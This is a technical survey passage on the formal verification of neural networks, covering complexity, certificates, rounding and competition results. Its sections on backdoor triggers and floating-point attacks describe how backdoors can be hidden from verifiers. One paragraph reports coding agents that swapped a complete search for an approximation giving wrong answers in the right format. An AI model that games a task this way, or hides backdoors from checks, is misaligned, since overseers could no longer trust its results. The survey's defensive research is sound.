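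The entries for linear specifications with a variable width are less certain than the others. Alsmann and colleagues give a brief proof based on the theorem that solvable linear programs have short solutions, but they don't work out how rounding affects the proof. For instance, an input that must equal ⅓ becomes ⅓ rounded to the given width, and if the width is a million bits, writing out that value takes a million digits.

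Extreme quantisation produces binarised networks, in which most weights and signals are +1 or −1. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark contained three such networks for recognising traffic signs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and that no tool proved any instance safe. Binarised networks are hard to verify partly because straight lines give only loose bounds on a unit that jumps from −1 to +1.

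### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds part of its output back into itself at each step, so it can process sequences of any length. With exact arithmetic, one number can store unlimited information. The hardness proof for four-unit layers stored "true, false, true" as 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A network can read the first digit of such a number q by computing 4q − 2 and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 0 for the digit 1 and 1 for the digit 3. It can then delete the digit by subtracting it from 4q, which here gives 4 · 29/64 − 1 = 13/16, or 0.31 in base 4.

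Two such numbers can represent the tape of a Turing machine to the left and right of its current position. Siegelmann and Sontag used this idea in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) to simulate any Turing machine with a recurrent network. Whether a recurrent network ever produces a bad output is therefore undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers correctly for every network.

Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. If the number of steps is limited, a verifier can unroll the network into one copy per step, as bounded model checking does for circuits. If every number has a fixed width, the network is a circuit with memory, and verification is PSPACE-complete. A network with 100 state values of eight bits each has 800 bits of memory, and therefore 2^800 possible states.

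### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule or a road map. It keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates that list using the sum of the neighbours' lists. For a given graph, this is an ordinary network with fixed connections, so the usual verifiers apply. Verification becomes harder when a specification covers graphs of every size.

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2023) proves that the verification problem is undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs, if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and their node labels are expressive enough. The problem is decidable for networks that classify single nodes if the number of neighbours per node is limited. After k rounds of updates, a node's result depends only on nodes at most k steps away. With at most three neighbours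 per node and two rounds, that is at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes, so a verifier has finitely many graph shapes to check. With ten neighbours and five rounds, the limit is 73,811 nodes, so verification may still be impractical even though it is decidable.

### Transformers

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether there is any input text that a given transformer accepts. This is undecidable under assumptions that theorists commonly make: texts of unlimited length, exact arithmetic and attention that can pick out individual positions. A text can then spell out the whole run of a Turing machine, and attention can compare each tape cell with its contents one step earlier. If the transformer accepts only correct runs that halt, deciding whether it accepts some text means deciding whether the machine halts.

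Limiting the text's length makes the problem decidable. Evidence for a yes answer is then a text within the limit, so the problem is in NP if the limit is comparable to the transformer's size, and in NEXPTIME if the limit may be exponentially larger.

Fixed-width arithmetic also helps by limiting what attention can do on long texts. With eight bits after the binary point, an attention weight below 1/512 rounds to 0. A transformer that spreads its attention evenly over 600 positions therefore gives each of them a weight of 0. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is solvable in NEXPTIME for some kinds of quantised transformer and NEXPTIME-hard for others.

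Deployed language models have a maximum text length and finite-precision arithmetic, so undecidability does not apply to them. Exhaustive search is still infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, allows about 10^4701 texts of 1,000 tokens.

### Networks trained as logic gates

A logic-gate network is a Boolean circuit found by training. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Every unit reads two signals, and training selects one of the 16 possible two-input gates for it. Gradient descent can't work with gates directly, so training replaces each gate with a polynomial, as in the verification of multipliers. AND, for example, becomes xy. A unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 polynomials, and training adjusts the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. For classification,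 each class has its own group of outputs, and the circuit picks the class whose group contains the most 1s.

All the circuit methods apply to the result. A verifier can translate the gates into clauses, add a small circuit that compares the counts, and run a SAT solver. It needs no relaxation, and rounding cannot make the deployed circuit differ from the verified one.

When inputs that are not bits are encoded as bits, some bit patterns may not correspond to any possible input. For example, a designer might represent a brightness value by three bits for "above ¼", "above ½" and "above ¾". The pattern in which only the last bit is 1 can never occur, but the solver may return it as a counterexample unless clauses exclude it.

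Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT encoding to check logic gate networks for fairness and global robustness. Global robustness covers all inputs, not just those near one example. Each check uses two copies of the circuit to search for two similar inputs that receive different classes. On five datasets, they found that the networks were well suited to verification and still predicted accurately.

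Verification remains coNP-complete in the worst case, since training could produce any circuit. Size also limits verification. A 2024 version for image recognition reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, and a robustness check that compares two copies would have to handle twice as many.

### The order of "exists" and "for all"

The question has as much influence on the complexity as the network. Wurm's analysis starts from the fact that y = ReLU(z) means the same as

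(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)

Combining one such condition for each unit gives a formula that describes the whole network, with a length proportional to the network's size. Stating a property of the network puts the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all" in front of this formula. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the number of alternations between these quantifiers limits how high in the polynomial hierarchy the problem can be. This method works only if the unknowns are the network's inputs, not its weights.

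| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Do two networks agree on every input? | for all x | coNP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when one input rises? | for all x and x′ | coNP-complete |
| Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | for all x and x′ | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger, with values from a finite list, force a class? | exists trigger, for all x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
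| Does every input have a small change that alters its class? | for all x, exists change | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Can small errors in the weights cause a violation? | exists weights, exists x | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Can changing a few weights repair the network? | exists weights, for all x | in Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights come from a finite list |

Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for questions that begin with "for all".

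### Equivalence and compressed networks

Engineers often compress a trained network by rounding its weights or removing units, and then want to know whether the compressed network still behaves like the original. As with circuits, a verifier can feed the same inputs to both networks and compare the outputs.

Deciding whether two networks are exactly equivalent is coNP-complete. For a formula with m clauses, the clause network from the hardness proof outputs more than (m − 1)/3 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Subtracting (m − 1)/3 and applying a final ReLU gives a network g that outputs 0 everywhere in the box if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches ⅓ if it is satisfiable. Checking whether g is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 therefore decides SAT.

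Compression nearly always changes the outputs slightly, so engineers usually allow a tolerance ε. Teuber, Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding equivalence within this tolerance is also coNP-complete. For a classifier, the two networks may instead need to choose the same class on every input. If one network scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51, the scores differ by only 0.02 but the chosen classes differ.

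Verifiers can use the similarity between the two networks. Suppose rounding changes the unit ReLU(1.02x − 0.49y) to ReLU(x − 0.5y), with x and y between 0 and 1. Bounding each unit separately puts the first between 0 and 1.02 and the second between 0 and 1, so their outputs might differ by as much as 1.02. But the difference between the two weighted sums is 0.02x + 0.01y, which is at most 0.03, and the outputs differ by no more than that because ReLU never enlarges a difference. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) propagates bounds on such differences through the networks layer by layer.

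This works well when one network is a copy of the other with rounded weights, because each unit has a counterpart. A small network trained from scratch to imitate a large one has no matching units, so the verifier loses this advantage. SAT sweeping has a similar problem on circuits with few internal matches.

### Monotonicity and secret inputs

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. In credit scoring, for example, regulators may require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. A verifier checks this by comparing the outputs of two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the one being raised.

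The network g can also be used to prove that checking monotonicity is coNP-hard. The proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 and makes the output ReLU(g(x) − t). If g is always 0, the output is always 0, so it is monotonic. If g reaches ⅓ at some x, the output there falls from ⅓ to 0 as t rises from 0 to ⅓.

Non-interference requires that secret inputs have no effect on the output. It is equivalence between two copies of the network that share public inputs but have separate secret inputs. If every input is secret, the property requires the network to be constant, which for g is again true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

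Wurm considers exact non-interference too strict for trained networks, because any correlation between the secret and the other data will usually leave some trace in the weights. A condition with a simple tolerance, such as "changing the secret moves the output by at most 0.01", still has only a single "for all", so checking it stays in coNP. Wurm proposes comparing two groups of people and requiring that, for every member of either group, the other group contains someone with almost the same output. This condition has the form "for all, there exists", which puts checking it in Π₂ᵖ. It is an open question whether the problem is complete for that class.

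### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Until 2026, the VNN-COMP specification format could not describe properties that involve several networks or several copies of the same network, but a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can. The competition included two sets of 50 such properties for ACAS Xu, the small collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested, and allowed about 100 seconds per instance.

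| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | no results | no results | 50 |

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of the two sets when they published the results. "Isomorphic" here probably refers to networks with the same layout but different weights, not to renamed inputs as in the section on circuit isomorphism. Results on the first set show that current tools can prove relations between networks of this size. Every property in the monotonic set was false, so that set tests only whether tools can find counterexamples.

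Another benchmark, on predicting how long aircraft parts will last, mixes local monotonicity properties with other kinds. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The monotonicity properties cover only shifts of 5% to 20% from particular data points.

### Backdoor triggers

Trigger detection is the patch problem from the first section. Wurm's proof that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete uses a network that counts the true clauses of a formula. The patch encodes some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the image encodes the others.

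An example is the formula (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v), with u in the patch and v outside it. The network outputs class 2 if the number of true clauses is below 1.5, and class 1 otherwise. If u = 0, one of the two clauses is false whatever v is, so the network always outputs class 2 and u = 0 is a trigger. If u = 1, both clauses are true and the network outputs class 1. In general, a trigger exists exactly when some setting of the patch makes the formula unsatisfiable, and deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

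A scan could run a robustness verifier on every possible patch, but a patch of ten pixels with 256 grey levels has 2^80 settings, about 1.2 × 10^24. A practical scan would need far fewer queries. Suppose a scan always gave the right answer with polynomially many queries and polynomial other work, where each query could depend on earlier answers. Each robustness query is a coNP question, which an NP oracle can answer, so trigger detection would be in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Because trigger detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, all of Σ₂ᵖ would then be in Δ₂ᵖ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that level.

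This doesn't rule out scans that are usually right, or that are fast on most networks. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, searches for a trigger by gradient descent but isn't guaranteed to find one. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines sampling with bounds on the network's output to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

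Gradient methods also let pixel values vary continuously, which changes the problem. In Wurm's network, the value ½ makes both u and ¬u count as false, so the network gives the clause (u ∨ ¬u) the value 0 at u = ½, although the clause is true for u = 0 and u = 1. A continuous search would therefore report a trigger that no patch of zeros and ones can produce. Wurm suggests that this may be why such methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but the example is artificial and no experiment has tested the explanation. It is not known whether the continuous version is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

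Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted backdoors.

### Faulty weights

Radiation, tampering or imprecise analog hardware can alter a network's stored weights. Deciding whether such errors can make the network violate a property is ∃ℝ-complete, because its layers then multiply unknowns together (see the first section).

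Wurm's proof needs only identity units, which pass their weighted sum through unchanged. It fixes the input at 1, so a connection with weight p outputs p. Suppose the network outputs p, r, q and q · p, where the weight q is used on two connections, and the unsafe outputs are those that satisfy

q = r, q · p = 1, p + p = r

These equations give 2p² = 1, so p = 1/√2 and r = √2. The only fault that causes a violation therefore has irrational weights. Other combinations of such sums and products can encode any system of polynomial equations.

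Tighter tolerances do not make the worst case easier. In the example, it would be enough for p to vary between 0.70 and 0.71, and for q and r to vary between 1.41 and 1.42. The proof still works when the permitted error shrinks as any fixed power of the number of weights. It requires some weights to be used twice, as in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many places in an image. The complexity is unknown when every weight is used once, or when only one weight can be wrong.

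For digital hardware, where each weight has finitely many possible values, the problem is in NP, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the faulty weights and then verify a normal network. The ∃ℝ result matters most for analog chips, whose weights vary continuously. Mixed-integer programming cannot express the continuous version in polynomial size unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Interval bounds still apply, since they can enclose a product of two uncertain numbers, but they may be too loose to prove the property.

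### Questions about networks with few inputs

Whether having few inputs makes verification easier also depends on the property being checked. For a deep network with one input, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. But Froese and colleagues show that surjectivity, meaning that every real number occurs as an output, can be decided in polynomial time for such a network. The function is continuous and piecewise linear, so it is surjective exactly when it goes to +∞ at one end and −∞ at the other. This depends only on the two outermost slopes, which a program can find without examining the possibly billions of pieces in between. With two inputs, deciding surjectivity is also NP-hard.

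A network is injective if different inputs never give the same output. For a single layer with n ReLU units and d inputs, a program can decide this in (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial. With five inputs, the first factor is 7,776, whereas 1,000 units can divide the input space into trillions of regions. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with a second hidden layer, so this advantage disappears.

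They prove the same hardness for computing the Lipschitz constant, even for networks with one hidden layer. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it, so it bounds how much any small disturbance to the input can change the output.

### Counting violations

An ordinary verifier gives the same result for a network that fails on one input in a billion as for one that fails on half of its inputs. Counting the violations would distinguish them. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems of counting how many pieces of short, checkable evidence exist, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula.

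If each input comes from a finite list of values, counting violations is in #P, because running the network on an input shows whether it is a violation. Counting is also #P-hard, because on inputs of zeros and ones the clause network exceeds (m − 1)/3 exactly at the satisfying assignments, so counting its violations counts the formula's solutions. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved #P-completeness in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* and proposed an exact method and a faster randomised one that bounds the count with high probability. Wurm expects the counting versions of monotonicity and similar properties to be #P-complete too, but gives no proof.

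Seinosuke Toda proved that a program that could solve #P problems in one step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection, in polynomial time. Approximate counting is much easier. A program can use random hash functions, like those in Xu's protocol for value symmetries, to estimate the number of violations to within a few percent with polynomially many queries to an NP oracle. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to binarised networks in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, using a SAT solver in place of the oracle.

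With real-valued inputs, there may be infinitely many violations, so the natural measure is the share of the box's volume they occupy. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard even for a single region defined by linear inequalities.

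## Deciding whether to trust a verdict

When a verifier finds a violation, it outputs a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the design to confirm the violation. A verdict of "verified" can't be checked this way because it covers every input. The user has to trust a large program tuned for speed, unless the program also outputs a certificate, a record of its proof steps that a small independent program can check.

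### Proofs from SAT solvers

The clauses a CDCL solver learns already form a proof. For the miter of the two XOR circuits, the solver learned (¬x ∨ ¬y), (¬x) and (¬y), and then had no assignments left to try. A file in DRAT, a widely used proof format, lists these clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

To check a clause, the checker assumes it is false and derives the values that follow. For (¬x ∨ ¬y), it sets x and y to 1. The formula then forces p = q = 0 and r = s = 1, so f and g are both 0 and a clause for m fails. The new clause therefore follows from the formula, and later steps may use it. The checker never guesses a value, which makes it much simpler than the solver.

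DRAT also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, such as those that define a new variable, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The file also records which clauses the solver deleted, so that the checker can drop them too.

The LRAT format adds hints to each step that list, in order, the earlier clauses the checker needs. The checker then doesn't have to search for them, and its code is simple enough for researchers to prove correct. As Green and colleagues describe, proof checking often has two stages. An ordinary program called an elaborator fills in the missing details, then a formally verified checker checks the result. A bug in the elaborator can make a valid proof fail but can't make an invalid one pass.

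VeriPB proofs use linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which makes counting easy. Suppose three items must each go into one of two boxes, and each box holds at most one item. The requirements for the items are

a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1, b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1, c₁ + c₂ ≥ 1

and the limits for the boxes are

a₁ + b₁ + c₁ ≤ 1, a₂ + b₂ + c₂ ≤ 1

Adding the first group shows that the six variables sum to at least 3, and adding the second shows that they sum to at most 2. With n + 1 items and n boxes, the same proof takes about 2n additions, while resolution needs exponentially many steps. DRAT can also avoid this exponential growth, for example by introducing new variables.

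Certificates let engineers use solvers that nobody has reviewed. Green and colleagues cite cases in which coding agents, asked for faster programs, replaced a complete search with an approximation that gave wrong answers in the right format. The group's own SAT solvers, which an agent wrote for an average of $37 each, must supply a satisfying assignment or a proof with every answer. A general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred of these programs won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

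A checked proof shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula describes the two circuits correctly. If the translator dropped one design's last output, for example, the resulting proof would be valid but wouldn't show that the complete circuits are equivalent.

### How long proofs can be

A solver that learns 5,000 clauses a second, each with 40 terms of four bytes, writes almost 3 gigabytes of proof per hour. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes that any division of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² in the same group.

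Checking a proof takes time polynomial in the combined length of the formula and the proof, so a short proof is quick to check. But no proof format is likely to have polynomial-length proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. If one did, unsatisfiability would be in NP and NP would equal coNP, which most researchers believe is false. The same argument applies to proofs that a neural network is safe, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

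### Certificates for neural networks

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits on ReLU units. Each certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search. At the end of each branch, every unit's state is either fixed or irrelevant, and the certificate must prove that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

Their example has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The network computes

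b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

and outputs f₂. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It can't, because b₂ is always negative. The proof tree has three final cases.

| Case | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First unit on, second off | none needed | the output is 0, which is below 0.25 |
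| Both units on | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

In the first case, b₁ is at most 0 because the unit is off, so the left side is at most −1 and cannot equal 0. In the last case, the certificate combines b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = b₁ and b₂ = −2f₁ so that b₁ and f₁ cancel. The certificate only has to store the multiplier for each equation. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints of a case contradict each other.

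The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property, and that each split covers both states of a unit. It then adds up the equations in each final case. This requires no division, so rounding errors are less of a problem.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where Marabou reported 113 properties as safe. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than the original verification. But Marabou ran without several methods for tightening bounds, because they could not yet produce proofs. The 5.7% doesn't include the slowdown from leaving those methods out.

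The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per property. Only 77 cases failed the check, but they left gaps in the proofs of 16 properties. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore reached correct verdicts on these cases with invalid proofs.

### Shorter proofs and better checkers

In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of units, and the proof grows with it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that aren't needed to derive the final contradiction, many of which are bounds that the verifier tightened along the way. This reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues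 (2025) instead divide the proof into two parts, one about a smaller, simplified network and one showing that the simplification is valid for the original.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the first checker for Marabou's proofs was part of Marabou itself. They recommend writing checkers in functional programming languages, which let a developer both run a program and prove it correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began work on such a checker for Marabou, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the result as the first certified checker for network verification. Proving a full verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, because it is a complex library that has to run on several platforms.

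The certified checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) compromise between trust and speed. Their verifier, also called PICID, uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL to set the states of the ReLU units and Marabou to handle the linear constraints. It merges CaDiCaL's LRAT proof with Marabou's multipliers into one proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An existing checker, Carcara, then checks this proof with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other software can translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle.

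Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. It gave one wrong "safe" verdict in the tests, and the proof showed which steps may have caused the error.

Marabou simplifies each problem before the search, and PICID's proofs don't cover this step. A bug there could lead to a valid proof about a network that differs from the original. Seufert and Scholl's equivalence checker for circuits with memory avoids this gap by converting its certificate back to the original designs.

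### Rounding errors

Most certificates and verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so it rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. The order of addition can therefore change a result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

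Suppose a network outputs ReLU(ω + x − ω), with ω = 16,777,216 and x between 0 and 1. Over the real numbers, this equals x. A computer that works from left to right outputs 0 for every x, while one that cancels the large numbers first outputs x. A verifier that uses the first order will "prove" that the output never exceeds 0.5, but a computer that uses the second order outputs 1 at x = 1.

Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the bounds always contain the exact result in real arithmetic, but a device's rounded output can still fall outside them. For x = 1, a verifier that cancels the large numbers first correctly proves that the exact output is 1, but a device that works from left to right outputs 0.

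Ordinary networks rarely contain such large weights. Their rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the output is very close to the threshold. But a verifier that claims to cover every input has to handle those cases too, and an attacker can look for them.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard took ordinary trained image classifiers and adjusted the brightness of images until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around them. They then found inputs inside the supposedly safe region that the network misclassified when run.

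In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built the fault into the network instead. They used very large weights, much like ω above, to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. Adding a little noise to the weights stopped this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended the attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. The unit ReLU(ω + x − ω) could serve as a detector, since at x = 1 it outputs 0 on some machines and 1 on others. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including methods that correctly bound the real-valued output.

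An exact certificate rules out rounding errors in the verifier, but not in the deployed network. To account for those, the verifier has to model the device's arithmetic, including the order of operations. This is easier for fixed-point networks with a specified order of operations and rounding rule, and easiest for logic-gate networks, which do not round at all.

### Wrong verdicts at VNN-COMP 2026

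VNN-COMP does not require proofs of safety. When two tools' verdicts conflict, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool therefore loses points for a false "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list the errors on the regular track, including missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 others |
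| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had no recorded errors. The totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are far less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output.

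The number of recorded errors is only a lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports "safe" if the outputs it finds stay within the limits, a method its developer describes as unsound. The competition counted 204 of these verdicts as proofs and only two as errors. Under the competition's scoring, guessing "safe" raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of the guess being caught as wrong is below one in 16.

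ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. But on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark contains no easily found counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample to any of its 200 claims. Some of those claims may still be false, and without certificates they cannot be checked quickly.

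SoundnessBench tests for such errors with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which trains a network to misclassify a chosen input while resisting attacks that start from other points nearby. The 2026 version had 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, Vibecheck for 39, and SuperSimple's plain gradient search for none. Several tools proved 14 instances safe. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, made its only recorded error on the remaining instance.

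### Which counterexamples count

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input limits, which could make a true property look false. The triangle network from the section on verifiers never outputs more than 2 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit (1.0001, 0, 0), where the output is 2.0002. One tool could then receive points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

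In 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and compared the output with the specification. If the output fell short of violating the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers could not use its answer to penalise a tool that had proved the property.

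The new rule prevents tolerances from turning a safe instance into an unsafe one, but it doesn't remove the rounding problem, because ONNX Runtime also uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the threshold may be valid on one system and invalid on another. Using the same software for every check makes the competition's decision repeatable, but not necessarily correct for the real-valued network.

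### Errors in the specification

A sound verifier with a checked proof can still give false confidence if the specification is wrong. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reports that in the first verification runs of new hardware designs at IBM, typically about 20% of the properties were true only for a trivial reason. These results always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

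The arbiter property G (r₁ → F g₁), "every request eventually leads to a grant", shows how this happens. If a mistake in the assumptions keeps r₁ at 0, no request ever occurs, and the property holds even for an arbiter that never grants anything. To catch such errors, the IBM team's method also produces an example run in which the property holds for a non-trivial reason. If no such run exists, an engineer knows to look for a mistake.

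A small numerical change can alter what a picture shows, and the usual mistake with image classifiers is to assume that it never does. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues changed images of handwritten digits, within the limits for which a network was provably robust, until people read a different digit. The network kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, but that answer was now wrong.

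If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, any picture can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label both a 3 and an 8 correctly and be robust around both. Smaller limits make such conflicts less likely, but the verifier cannot detect them because it has no independent definition of a 3.

### A checklist for readers

| Item | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Property | What exactly did the tool prove? Could it be true for a trivial reason? Would a correct design ever violate it? |
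| Input region | Which inputs does the proof cover? Can the system receive others in use? Does the right answer stay the same throughout the region? |
| Arithmetic | Does the proof concern real numbers or the number format of the device? If real numbers, how far is the output from the threshold, compared with possible rounding errors? |
| Tool | Is the method sound in theory? How has this version performed on benchmarks with known answers? Did "unknown" or a timeout count as safe? |
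| Certificate | Did an independent program check the proof? Does it cover preprocessing and the translation from the original design? |

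## Weaker guarantees for models too large to verify

Exact verifiers cannot handle current language models, and many image classifiers are also too large for them. The table lists the main weaker guarantees that developers can use instead.

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A limit on the share of inputs that fail | Inputs in use come from the tested distribution | Thousands of test runs or more |
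| Randomised smoothing | The class stays the same within some distance of one input, with a small chance of error | Independent random noise | About 100,000 runs per input, and lower accuracy |
| Conformal prediction | A set of answers contains the right one at a stated rate | New inputs resemble the calibration inputs | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples |
| Compact proof | A lower bound on one network's accuracy | A known input distribution | Understanding the network's mechanism |
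| Heuristic argument | An estimate based on the network's structure, without proof | The argument leaves out no important structure | Methods that are still under development |
| Proof about the output | A program or circuit that the model wrote meets its specification on every input | The specification is right | Writing the specification and the proof |

### "Almost always" and "always"

Suppose a model passes all 6,905 tests on randomly drawn inputs. If it failed on 0.1% of inputs or more, the chance of passing every test would be below 0.1%. The tester can therefore claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the model is right on at least 99.9% of inputs from that distribution. The confidence is below 100% because the sample might have missed the model's failures by chance. Even if the claim is true, the model may still fail on up to 0.1% of inputs.

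Such a claim is much weaker than "the model is right on every input". A service with ten million requests a day could still produce up to 10,000 errors a day. An attacker can also look for a failing input and send it repeatedly. The faulty absolute-value module from the section on synthesis is wrong on only one of 4.3 billion inputs, −2^31, so it satisfies "right with probability 0.999", but anyone who knows that input can make it fail every time. The claim also no longer applies if the inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

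Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many tests. To show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about 6.9 billion tests without a failure.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose robustness is easier to prove. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The class cannot change within the distance

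R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

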